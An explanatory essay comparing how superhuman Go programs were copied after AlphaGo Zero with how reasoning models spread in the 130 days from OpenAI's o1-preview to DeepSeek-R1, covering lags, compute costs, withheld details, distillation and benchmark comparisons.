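# From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: did the training of reasoning models spread like self-play in Go?

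## The systems compared and what it means to copy a capability

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and kept nearly all of the training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar strength. It made the model's trained parameters (its weights) free to download and described most of its method. Something similar had happened in the board game Go. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described a program that had taught itself to play far above human level, and within months outsiders had open programs of superhuman strength.

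In both cases, training depends on a reward that a program can compute without human judgment, by checking who won the game or whether the final answer matches the correct one. Whether such a check always makes a capability cheap and easy to copy depends on what exactly spread in each case, how fast, and who paid for it.

If rivals can rebuild a capability within months, the leader's commercial advantage lasts only months, and so does any safeguard that relies on few companies having the capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how, as training costs fall, more developers can afford any given level of performance, while the biggest spenders get even more for their money and so tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Protective measures have to be put in place between a capability's discovery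 and its spread. The basic version of the paper's model assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements at the same time. If a leader keeps a method secret, that assumption fails, and the length of the interval depends on how fast others can work the method out.

Recent estimates of the interval are short. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and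 that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. That release is consistent with Amodei's estimate, since performance on general benchmarks is different from cyber capability, and Epoch AI's later cyber figure falls within his range.

### Three Go programs and two language models

AlphaGo, DeepMind's original program, learned from 30 million positions played by human experts and then improved by playing against itself. It chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations and counts how often it visits each. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

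AlphaGo Zero, introduced in October 2017, used no human games. It started with only the rules of Go, learned by playing against itself, and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo.

AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) began each training run with random parameters and supplied no knowledge of the game except its rules. They trained a separate network for each game, so only the method carried over from Go to chess, not the learned skill.

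Most of what outsiders know about o1 comes from OpenAI's launch-day post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). According to the post, OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent on each answer. The post did not give the algorithm, the data or the source of the reward.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its existing language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, which also made it better at ordinary tasks such as writing.

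### One checked answer

DeepSeek-V3-Base is a base model, meaning a language model that has only been pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The system tries different actions, and a training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. A reward is verifiable when a mechanical check sets it, and the program that performs the check is called the verifier.

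A model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. It writes that 33 are divisible by 3, 20 by 5 and 6 by both, calculates 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, and puts 47 in a box. The verifier compares the boxed answer with a stored answer, also 47, and returns a reward of 1. Another attempt omits the subtraction, ends on 53 and gets 0. The training algorithm then makes attempts like the first more likely and attempts like the second less likely. The working is not graded, so an attempt with two errors that cancel gets the same reward for correctness as one with no errors. DeepSeek checked mathematics this way, and for programming problems it ran the model's code against test cases.

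In Go and chess, the rules serve as the verifier because they determine whether the final position is a win, a loss or (in chess) a draw. The games come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength and never runs out of games to learn from. In mathematics, however, somebody has to supply the questions and, usually, the answers.

Distillation is a different way to copy a capability, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a strong model's outputs, such as R1's written solutions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this use of the word inaccurate, but it remains common. DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into several small models and released those too.

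### Four things that can spread

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines diffusion as the spread of artifacts, such as trained models, code and datasets, among different actors. For this comparison, it is useful to ask which artifact spread and whether anything other than an artifact did. When people say that a capability has spread, they may mean that others know it works, have the recipe, can retrain it themselves, or hold the finished weights.

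Once o1 was announced on 12 September 2024, any competitor could read that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale. Even without the details, this helped, because a competitor no longer had to fear that the whole effort would fail. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, where one success leads others to put more effort into achieving the same thing. Several laboratories did follow o1 within months, but it is harder to establish how many had already started, so their work can't all be attributed to the announcement.

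Recipes spread more slowly and tend to be incomplete. DeepSeek published its algorithm and its reward rules. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to repeat the work, notes that DeepSeek did not publish the training data or the full configuration of the training stages. A hundred days after the release, research groups were still running experiments to find out which choices mattered. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a recipe from very little information. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

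Retraining a capability independently takes compute as well as knowledge of the method. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) describes how volunteers copied AlphaZero's chess play. DeepMind had described its algorithms but released no source code or weights. The volunteers had a working system, Leela Chess, by the end of 2017, within weeks of DeepMind's paper, and then trained it on computers that people lent them. Leela beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018 and drew level with the best conventional chess engines around February 2019, whereas DeepMind's own training run had taken nine hours. Most of the delay came after the volunteers had understood the method. Richer imitators could shorten it by using more hardware. Facebook's Go program ELF OpenGo reached superhuman level after two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, according to *Mobile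 Networks for Computer Go* (2020).

Once someone releases a model's trained weights, they can spread as fast as people can download them. *Learning to Play* (2026) contrasts two open Go programs: Leela came without a trained network, so its community had to compute one, while PhoenixGo, from the Chinese company Tencent, came with one. Tanksley and Wunsch estimate that code and weights from DeepMind would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. Pilz and colleagues stress that a release is final, since the developer gives up all control over the copies. Someone who downloads R1 can run it, modify it and distil from it, but cannot learn from the weights alone how to repeat DeepSeek's training run, let alone how to improve on it.

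### Where the clock starts and where it stops

A lag is the time between a leader's result and a follower's comparable result, and both ends involve a choice.

For Go, the lag before a copy appeared can be counted from the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, from April 2017, when DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper to a journal, or from October 2017, when the paper was published. The first and last dates are nineteen months apart, so any copy's lag is nineteen months shorter when counted from the last. Tanksley and Wunsch report that attempts to copy the 2016 program failed, largely because outsiders could not easily get the expert games it had learned from. Counting from March 2016 therefore shows how long DeepMind had the capability more or less to itself, while counting from October 2017 measures how quickly others followed a published method that no longer needed those games.

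The same ambiguity applies to o1. The 130 days are counted from a product release, but OpenAI must have had a working reasoning model before then, so the lag from first success to DeepSeek's paper is longer by an amount that outsiders don't know. On launch day OpenAI also published scores for two models, o1-preview and a considerably stronger o1, but let users try only the weaker one, so copying o1 could mean matching either model.

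How long it took to catch up with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, depends on what counts as catching up. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta's OPT-175B, an explicit replication that was as good as GPT-3 and openly released, took 23 months, about three times as long.

Three standards are commonly used to judge whether a capability has been copied: a similar score, an independent retraining, and a complete open recipe. DeepSeek reached a similar score in 130 days, but its own release falls short of a complete open recipe. Open-R1, a project of the AI company Hugging Face, is a good example of that third standard. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) says the project aimed to distil R1's reasoning into other models, then repeat the pure reinforcement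 learning of R1-Zero, and finally rebuild the whole multi-stage pipeline, with open code and data.

Whether two models score similarly depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing the same, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. By this measure, R1 was about 4.3 months behind o1-preview. Across the models of 2026, the lag is four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions. The most likely explanation is that some developers train towards the public tests or fail to filter them out of their training data, though faulty hosting may also slightly lower open models' scores in private testing, according to the analysis.

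The analysis dates each gap by when the open model caught up. Using the closed model's date instead would make recent gaps look too short, because the count would leave out slow cases where no open model has caught up yet. A milder form of the same problem affects studies of R1. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, so the 130 days are a fast case, which is partly why people write about them.

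### Four tests for the comparison

To compare how Go programs and reasoning models spread, we need to know four things: how long copying took, how much compute it required, what information was missing, and how much the copiers depended on the leader's outputs.

Time means a lag with both dates and the finish line stated.

Compute means how much computing power the follower used relative to the leader, including failed experiments where anyone has counted them. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that followers still need compute to find out what works. Some of any saving also comes from general progress. Pilz and colleagues cite findings that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition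 halves every nine months. If both rates applied to reasoning models, which is a guess, training would become about 1.6 times cheaper over 130 days. A follower that spends several times less than the leader after so short a wait must have some other advantage.

Missing information is whatever the leader withheld and the follower had to find out. DeepMind withheld code and weights, while OpenAI withheld its method and the model's raw chains of thought, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. A quick copy is stronger evidence that a method is easy to rediscover when the leader has withheld more. Groups that started from DeepSeek's paper had an easier task than DeepSeek, so their speed is weaker evidence of this.

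The last test, dependence on the leader's outputs, is a matter of degree. Most of the reasoning datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined consist of solutions written by R1, so the models trained on them learned R1's skill from its outputs instead of discovering it independently. DeepSeek's own case is less clear. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the web pages used to pretrain its base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not include them deliberately. The Go copies also relied partly on other programs' outputs. Leela Zero, the Go program that inspired Leela Chess, at times trained on data from the stronger ELF networks and probably learned faster as a result, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

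Analysts disagree about how much such borrowing achieves. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article on a 2026 model from Moonshot, argues that the model is too strong for distillation from American models to have contributed more than a little. The article infers this from the model's results, without access to its training data. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that it can replace large-scale reinforcement learning for a model that has to reason in many kinds of setting. The difference between learning from a model's outputs and reproducing its training method matters in practice because a leader can hide or restrict outputs, as OpenAI did with o1's chains of thought, but cannot take back a method once competitors have worked it out.

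## How superhuman Go spread after AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in *Nature* on 19 October 2017, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017). According to the abstract, the program won 100 games to 0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

The source code for Leela Zero, the first open copy, appeared on 25 October, six days after the paper. Its first trained network, which was tiny, came out on 10 November. DeepMind's AlphaZero preprint appeared on 5 December. Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which had already beaten some of the world's best professionals, on 2 May 2018, 195 days after the *Nature* paper. KataGo, a program that needed far less computation to train, followed on 27 February 2019. The lag for Go was therefore six days to working code and a little over six months to a copy visibly better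 than the best humans.

### Programs that followed the 2016 paper

Companies had started earlier, working from the original AlphaGo paper of January 2016. The Japanese program Zen won one of three games against the former champion Cho Chikun in November 2016, without a handicap. Tencent's Fine Art beat the Japanese professional Ichiriki Ryo in March 2017. If a win over a professional counts as professional strength, Zen reached it about ten months after the paper and Fine Art about fourteen. Tanksley and Wunsch's remark that attempts to copy the 2016 program failed is therefore more accurate for open projects than for companies.

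The companies also moved to the newer method. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists Fine Art and Zen among the closed implementations of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and PhoenixGo, whose trained network Tencent gave away, among the open ones. In April 2018 PhoenixGo beat Fine Art 2–1 in the final of a computer Go tournament in Fuzhou, and Leela Zero came third. Six months after DeepMind's paper, open or soon-to-be-open programs were already competitive with a leading commercial one.

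### What DeepMind published and what it withheld

The AlphaGo Zero paper described the network layer by layer and gave the formula that training minimises. It also explained the training loop, in which the program plays itself using tree search and the network learns to predict both the winner and the moves that the search rates highest. A slide in Tian, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a talk by the leader of Facebook's project, lists what outsiders had to work with: "Impressive Results, No code, No model".

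Several settings were also missing. Tian and colleagues could not find two of them in either DeepMind paper. They set the constant that controls how readily the search tries unfamiliar moves to 1.5, and the "virtual loss", a temporary penalty that keeps parallel searches from all following the same line, to 1.0. The AlphaZero paper did not give the number of recent games to train on, so they used 500,000, as in AlphaGo Zero. It was also unclear whether the training targets should reflect the full spread of the search's visits throughout the game or switch to only the most-visited move late in the game. They used the full spread throughout.

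A team with enough hardware can settle questions like these by trying a few values, and Facebook's team published its answers. It also ran into problems that no paper had described. Early in training, its network overestimated White's chances, so the program resigned too soon when playing Black and the stored games became less varied. The team fixed this by sampling equally from games that Black won and games that White won.

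The AlphaGo Zero paper's most consequential omission was the number of machines that generated the self-play games. Without it, outsiders could not work out what the training run cost. Tian and colleagues thought generating the games was probably the largest part of that cost. Seven weeks later, DeepMind published the hardware figures for the successor program, AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues reported using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to play its games and 64 newer ones to train its network.

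The preprint also made the method simpler to copy. AlphaGo Zero had kept a "best player", which a new network replaced only after winning 55 per cent of the games in a test match. AlphaZero dropped the test matches and updated one network continuously. It still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Another version of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep and 40 days of training, was stronger still, and DeepMind did not repeat that larger run with AlphaZero. The open projects mostly compared themselves with the three-day version.

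DeepMind eventually put a reimplementation of AlphaZero on GitHub, as Birchfield noted in the forum thread *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*, but the open projects had already built their own.

### Leela Zero's volunteers

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto already had a Go program, Leela, when the *Nature* paper appeared. Within a day he had rebuilt DeepMind's full network and timed it on a consumer graphics card. The calculations in his mailing-list post, Pascutto (2017), *Zero performance*, show why the code was reproduced so much sooner than the playing strength.

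DeepMind's program took 0.4 seconds to evaluate about 1,600 positions before each move. Pascutto's card took 9.3 seconds. Assuming 200 moves per game, as he did, one card would need about 1,700 years to generate the 29 million games DeepMind had generated for its strongest network. Pascutto asked the list to tell him he had missed "a factor of 100 or more somewhere". He had not missed one. Another member replied that DeepMind had reportedly used thousands of TPUs.

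The discussion turned to reducing the computation. A network with half the layers and half the width would run about eight times faster, and searching 400 positions per move would reduce the computation by another factor of four. That cuts the estimate to roughly 50 years on one card, which a few hundred people could manage together. The work of starting small would not be wasted, because the small network's games could later be used to train a bigger one.

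Pascutto built Leela Zero from his older program's code and asked volunteers to run it. Each volunteer's computer downloaded the latest network, had it play games against itself and uploaded the games to a central server, where the project trained the next network. More than 500 machines were typically connected. The first network had a single layer with eight channels. The last, in February 2021, had 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each, the same size as DeepMind's largest.

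The project's documentation calls Leela Zero a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero. In DeepMind's design, the network could detect the edge of the board slightly more easily when playing Black. Leela Zero corrected this by adding an extra input that made the edge equally easy to detect when playing either colour.

It is harder to say when Leela Zero became superhuman. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described it as close to professional level in a headline on 5 February 2018. KataGo's author later judged that Leela Zero's network number 130 was about as strong as a top professional or slightly stronger, depending on the hardware. Tian and colleagues call Leela Zero superhuman in their 2019 paper but cite no match against professionals. They also describe their own program as the first open one to convincingly demonstrate superhuman play, which suggests they knew of no such match.

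Leela Zero most likely passed the best human players at some point in 2018, but games between programs don't show exactly when. ELF OpenGo beat a Leela Zero network from 25 April 2018 by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. But ELF never lost to a human in its test matches, so nobody knows how much stronger it was than professionals, and Leela Zero could have been 700 points weaker than ELF and still have beaten them. After ELF's release, Leela Zero sometimes trained on ELF's games, so its later strength came partly from ELF. ELF's result is the better one for dating the spread of superhuman Go.

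### ELF OpenGo's match against professionals

Facebook's team was also experienced. Tian had co-written an earlier Go program, Darkforest, which learned from human games to predict moves. Unlike Pascutto, the team could use a company's hardware.

In April 2018 Facebook trained a first model of its program, ELF, and tested it against four professionals: Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Each played five games, and ELF won all 20. The program ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulated continuations, while the humans had no time limit. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning.

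This is strong evidence, because if the professionals had had a 14 per cent chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 20 only about once in 20 tries. ELF did have weaknesses. Its estimate of its winning chances sometimes dropped suddenly, and it never fully mastered ladders, which are long chases across the board that a player has to read many moves ahead. The professionals gained the advantage in some of these positions but could not keep it.

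Other researchers can't exactly reproduce the model that won those games, because Facebook's team changed the code while it was training. For the 2019 paper, the team trained a second model from scratch that others can reproduce. It trained on 2,000 GPUs, played about 20 million games against itself in 16 days, and reached superhuman strength after nine days. This model never played the professionals, but the team rated it about 150 Elo points above the first one based on matches between programs, so it is safe to infer that it was superhuman. Facebook released both models, its code, and the self-play games from the second run.

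ELF was therefore a copy in every relevant sense, since it retrained the capability without DeepMind's data or weights and gave everyone else the finished product. It also needed resources on DeepMind's scale. Tian estimated in the talk that AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, 4.9 million games, would take 15.5 years on one GPU. Pascutto's figures, scaled to the same number of games and the smaller network, give about 140 years. The ninefold difference presumably comes from faster chips and better software, since Facebook's engineers ran work from several games on each GPU at once. Even at the lower estimate, few academic groups could have afforded the training.

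Go enthusiasts with no affiliation with DeepMind's project built Minigo, another copy of AlphaGo Zero, starting from an existing open program. Google provided some of their computing. *Minigo: A Case Study in Reproducing Reinforcement Learning Research* reports that after ten days of training on 800 TPUs, the program played evenly with Leela Zero.

### How KataGo saved a factor of fifty

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu, who wrote KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street, totaled the computing used in each of the main runs. The table below uses his totals except for Minigo's, which is its 800 chips multiplied by ten days.

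| Program | Main training run for Go | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| Minigo | 800 TPUs for 10 days | about 22 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for 13–14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | at most 28 GPUs for 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

ELF and KataGo used the same type of GPU, so the factor of about 50 between them is a fair comparison. A ratio of TPU-years to GPU-years would mean little because the chips differ. Wu's total for ELF only covers the run up to the point where Facebook took its final model, slightly before the 16 days ended.

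KataGo's first release, in February 2019, rested on a one-week run and did not yet have this result. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* dates the 19-day run to June, after Wu had fixed some major bugs, and reports that it overtook the earlier run in barely more than three days. KataGo's documentation puts the final network slightly above ELF's. The fifty-fold saving therefore came about 20 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and a little over a year after ELF's release.

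KataGo played 4.2 million games, between a fifth and a quarter as many as ELF. That accounts for a factor of four or five of the reduction in compute, so each game must also have taken roughly a tenth as much.

KataGo generated games with less compute partly by varying how deeply it searched. Each finished game gives the network only one noisy result, who won, so learning to judge positions requires many games. Learning to choose moves requires deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's first guess. AlphaZero searched 800 continuations on every move and ELF 1,600, which gives good moves to learn from but few games. KataGo searched deeply on a random quarter of its turns, using 600 continuations at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns it used only 100 at first and 200 later, to finish the game quickly. It learned move choice only from the deep searches. On average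 it searched 225 continuations per move early on and 400 later, at most a quarter of ELF's number.

Wu also got more information out of each game. In Go the winner is whoever controls more of the board, so KataGo was trained to predict the final owner of every point and the final score as well as the winner. If a player loses because one corner group dies, a program trained only on the result needs many games to learn which part of the board was responsible, whereas KataGo gets a correction for the corner itself.

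KataGo's network also grew during training. It started with 6 blocks of layers, moved up to 10 and then 15 in the first two days, and used the full 20 after seven and a half days. Early games are poor whatever the network's size, so it makes sense to play them with a small one, which takes less computation.

Wu considers the rationed search applicable to other problems and the ownership prediction specific to Go, though he thinks predicting the parts of a result could help elsewhere. Several of the techniques came from other open projects. Wu followed Leela Zero in growing the network, and Facebook's Darkforest in also training it to predict the opponent's reply. DeepMind's paper showed that self-play worked, but outsiders found much of the efficiency by building on each other's published code and results.

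### What a repeat costs in 2026

The most thoroughly documented recent run is for chess. Braun (2026), *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes training a program from random play on a single machine with eight GPUs. The training took two and a half days, or 480 GPU-hours, and used 3.25 million games. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours, just to generate its games, though its chips were much older.

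The final program reached a rating of 3,251 when allowed 100,000 searches per move, which takes an estimated five seconds or less. No human has reached 2,900, but human players are rated on a different scale from Braun's, which comes from matches against the chess engine Stockfish. Even in the hardest match, Braun limited Stockfish to 200,000 positions per move, whereas it examined 70 million per second in DeepMind's 2017 match. His program won that hardest match narrowly, with 25 wins, 56 draws and 19 losses. The run shows that one person can now train a very strong chess program from scratch in a weekend, but not that the program equals AlphaZero.

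The robotics researcher Eric Jang rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical in 2026. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), he says that the computing company Prime Intellect donated about $10,000, of which he spent roughly $4,000 on exploratory research and $3,000 on the final run. Anthropic's model Claude did much of the programming and ran many of the experiments. According to Jang's project page, the program, *AutoGo*, wins 77 per cent of its games against a recent KataGo network.

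That win rate overstates how easily he repeated AlphaGo Zero. Jang trained his program specifically to beat KataGo's networks, so it had a superhuman opponent from the start, and it may have learned to exploit weaknesses particular to KataGo. DeepMind had no such opponent. Jang himself says the first group to achieve something always needs far more computing than those who catch up, because the followers can use what already exists. With KataGo to train against, he found he could leave out some of Wu's techniques.

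Jang also found savings that don't depend on a strong opponent. Training first on a small 9×9 board teaches the network to judge finished positions, and much of that knowledge transfers to the full 19×19 board. AlphaGo Zero spent roughly its first 30 hours catching up with a program trained on human games, and Jang thinks starting on the small board can shorten that phase considerably. At the time of the interview, he was still checking whether his program could learn the full game from random play, so his $3,000 is the price of a strong Go program when KataGo is already available.

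## The 130 days from o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

The people who copied AlphaGo Zero worked from a paper that described its network and training loop. OpenAI's competitors had only a launch post with a table of scores, some charts and a few sample outputs.

### What OpenAI showed on 12 September 2024

OpenAI disclosed little about the method beyond its use of large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. It called the process "highly data-efficient" and said that the limits on scaling it up differed from those of pretraining.

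The two scaling charts, one for training and one for answering, gave competitors more information. Both showed accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The computing axes were logarithmic, so each further gain took several times as much computing as the last. Even so, competitors could infer from the charts that poor results from a small experiment might improve with a larger one.

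OpenAI's reasoning models did far better on the 2024 AIME problems than GPT-4o, its main model at the time. With one answer per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent, the released o1-preview 44.6 per cent and the unreleased o1 74.4 per cent. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per problem from o1 and picked among them with a learned scoring function, o1 solved 93 per cent.

OpenAI also wrote that the trained model noticed and corrected its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and tried a different approach when one failed. The post included o1-preview's full chain of thought for several problems, but ordinary users saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it hid the full text partly for competitive advantage and partly for safety. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, for example, so it could not train the model to keep that reasoning presentable, and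 it did not want to show users the unpolished text.

A competitor could recognise this kind of reasoning in its own model's output from the few published examples, but there were far too few to train on. OpenAI kept even the model's size secret. DeepSeek's later table comparing R1 with its rivals has dashes in place of o1's architecture and parameter counts.

Many of the likely ingredients were already public, and the literature review in *DeepSeek-R1* lists several. Researchers had shown in 2022 that prompting a model to write out intermediate steps improves its answers. A method called STaR, from the same year, trained models on their own chains of thought, keeping only those that ended in a correct answer. Other groups had tried rewarding individual steps. Outsiders did not know which combination OpenAI had scaled up, and some of their guesses were wrong.

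### Two Chinese previews in November

The first close competitor arrived 69 days after o1-preview, on 20 November 2024, when DeepSeek (2024) opened a chatbot running R1-Lite-Preview. DeepSeek claimed that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. It also published its own chart of AIME scores rising with the length of the reasoning. Unlike OpenAI, it let users read that reasoning as the model produced it.

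This release only gave people access to the model. DeepSeek promised open models but gave no date, and *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article on the launch, reports a limit of 50 messages a day. *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview*, an entry in a Chinese model directory, lists the model's rating as 1,450 on Codeforces, a programming contest site that uses chess-style ratings. OpenAI had reported 1,258 for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the preview scored below OpenAI's models.

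The speed surprised people who followed the field. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from the day of the launch, says its writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

A week later Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. In *QwQ*, dated 27 November, Willison (2024) described it as "clearly inspired by OpenAI's work on reasoning in o1". OODA Loop's *Alibaba releases an ‘open’ challenger to OpenAI’s o1 reasoning model* identifies it as the first rival to o1 that people could download under a permissive licence. At 32.5 billion parameters, the model was small enough to run on a well-equipped personal computer.

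QwQ scored 50.0 per cent on AIME, a little above o1-preview's 44.6, and DeepSeek later measured the same score for QwQ. On science questions, QwQ did worse than o1-preview, which scored 73.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Qwen reported 65.2 per cent for QwQ on GPQA, while DeepSeek measured 54.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The two teams may have used different questions or settings. Qwen also warned that the model sometimes switched languages or reasoned in circles without reaching an answer.

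Qwen released QwQ's weights but didn't explain how it trained the model. Its announcement names some research directions, including models that grade each reasoning step and reinforcement learning with feedback from a system. Qwen's training method may not have been very special. DeepSeek later applied its own reinforcement learning to an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and got 47.0 per cent on AIME and 55.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, about the same as QwQ.

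### From the full o1 to R1

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. DeepSeek later used a version dated 17 December, which it calls o1-1217, in its comparisons. On 19 December, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model that showed users its reasoning, but did not release the weights or describe the training. On 21 January 2025, Google reported that an updated version scored 73.3 per cent on AIME 2024, close to what OpenAI had reported for o1 in September.

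On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies presented reasoning models and described how they had trained them. Moonshot's paper on its model Kimi k1.5 reported a score of 77.5 per cent on AIME 2024, but Moonshot did not release the weights. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, without the tree search used in Go and without a model to grade individual steps.

DeepSeek released R1 the same day, with a technical report, and put the weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them commercially (DeepSeek, 2025). It explicitly allowed developers to train other models on R1's outputs. The code was for running the model, not training it. A later version of the paper has a sentence announcing the release of the training data, with "xxx" in place of the address. The journal's referees received the data as an attachment.

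Because the two papers came out at the same time, neither company could have learned its method from the other's paper. Both teams had found that a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning was enough to reach roughly o1's level in mathematics. They may not have been fully independent, since they could have exchanged ideas informally or learned from the same earlier research.

### Where R1 matched o1

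DeepSeek announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The table below compares R1 with o1-1217 and, where OpenAI's launch post gave a score, with o1-preview.

| Test | Subject | o1-preview | o1-1217 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | not given | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
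| LiveCodeBench | programming contests | not given | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | not given | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | not given | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | not given | 47.0% | 30.1% |

The claim of parity holds in mathematics and contest programming. On AIME, the difference between 79.8 and 79.2 per cent is less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question paper. The 32-point difference in Codeforces ratings means little, because the two ratings were obtained differently. DeepSeek had difficulty using o1-1217 from mainland China, so it copied that model's scores from official reports, but it rated R1 on problems from ten contests, using test cases written by experts.

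*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article on the release, reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks. DeepSeek's table shows the same count, though it lists Codeforces twice, once as a rating and once as a percentile. Counting wins also gives a tiny lead on AIME the same weight as a large deficit on SimpleQA.

That deficit of 17 points is the largest in the table, and it probably has little to do with reasoning. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model has to pick up in pretraining. GPT-4o scored 38.2 per cent on it, and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model as R1, scored 24.9, so OpenAI led by 13 points even without the two companies' reasoning models. o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 63.6 per cent on AIME but only 7.0 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek had caught up in the skills that reinforcement learning teaches well but was still behind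 in stored knowledge.

The claim that R1 had caught up is harder to support on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored below even o1-preview. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without the extra stages that made R1 readable and useful for ordinary tasks, scored 75.8 per cent, level with o1-1217. R1's lower score was therefore probably not due to a limit of the reinforcement learning. Something in the extra stages seems to have lowered its score on these science questions by about four points.

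On Aider-Polyglot, R1 was eight points behind o1. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt takes a long time and slows training. R1 nearly tied o1 on SWE-bench Verified, so the weakness did not extend to every kind of engineering task.

R1's training data may also have included the test questions, because AIME 2024 took place before July 2024, the cutoff date for the data in DeepSeek's base model. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, discarding about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75 per cent of its questions and o1-1217 solved 80 per cent, a difference of less than one question out of 15. The difference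 could reflect a small lead for o1 or chance, but R1 clearly had not just memorised the older problems.

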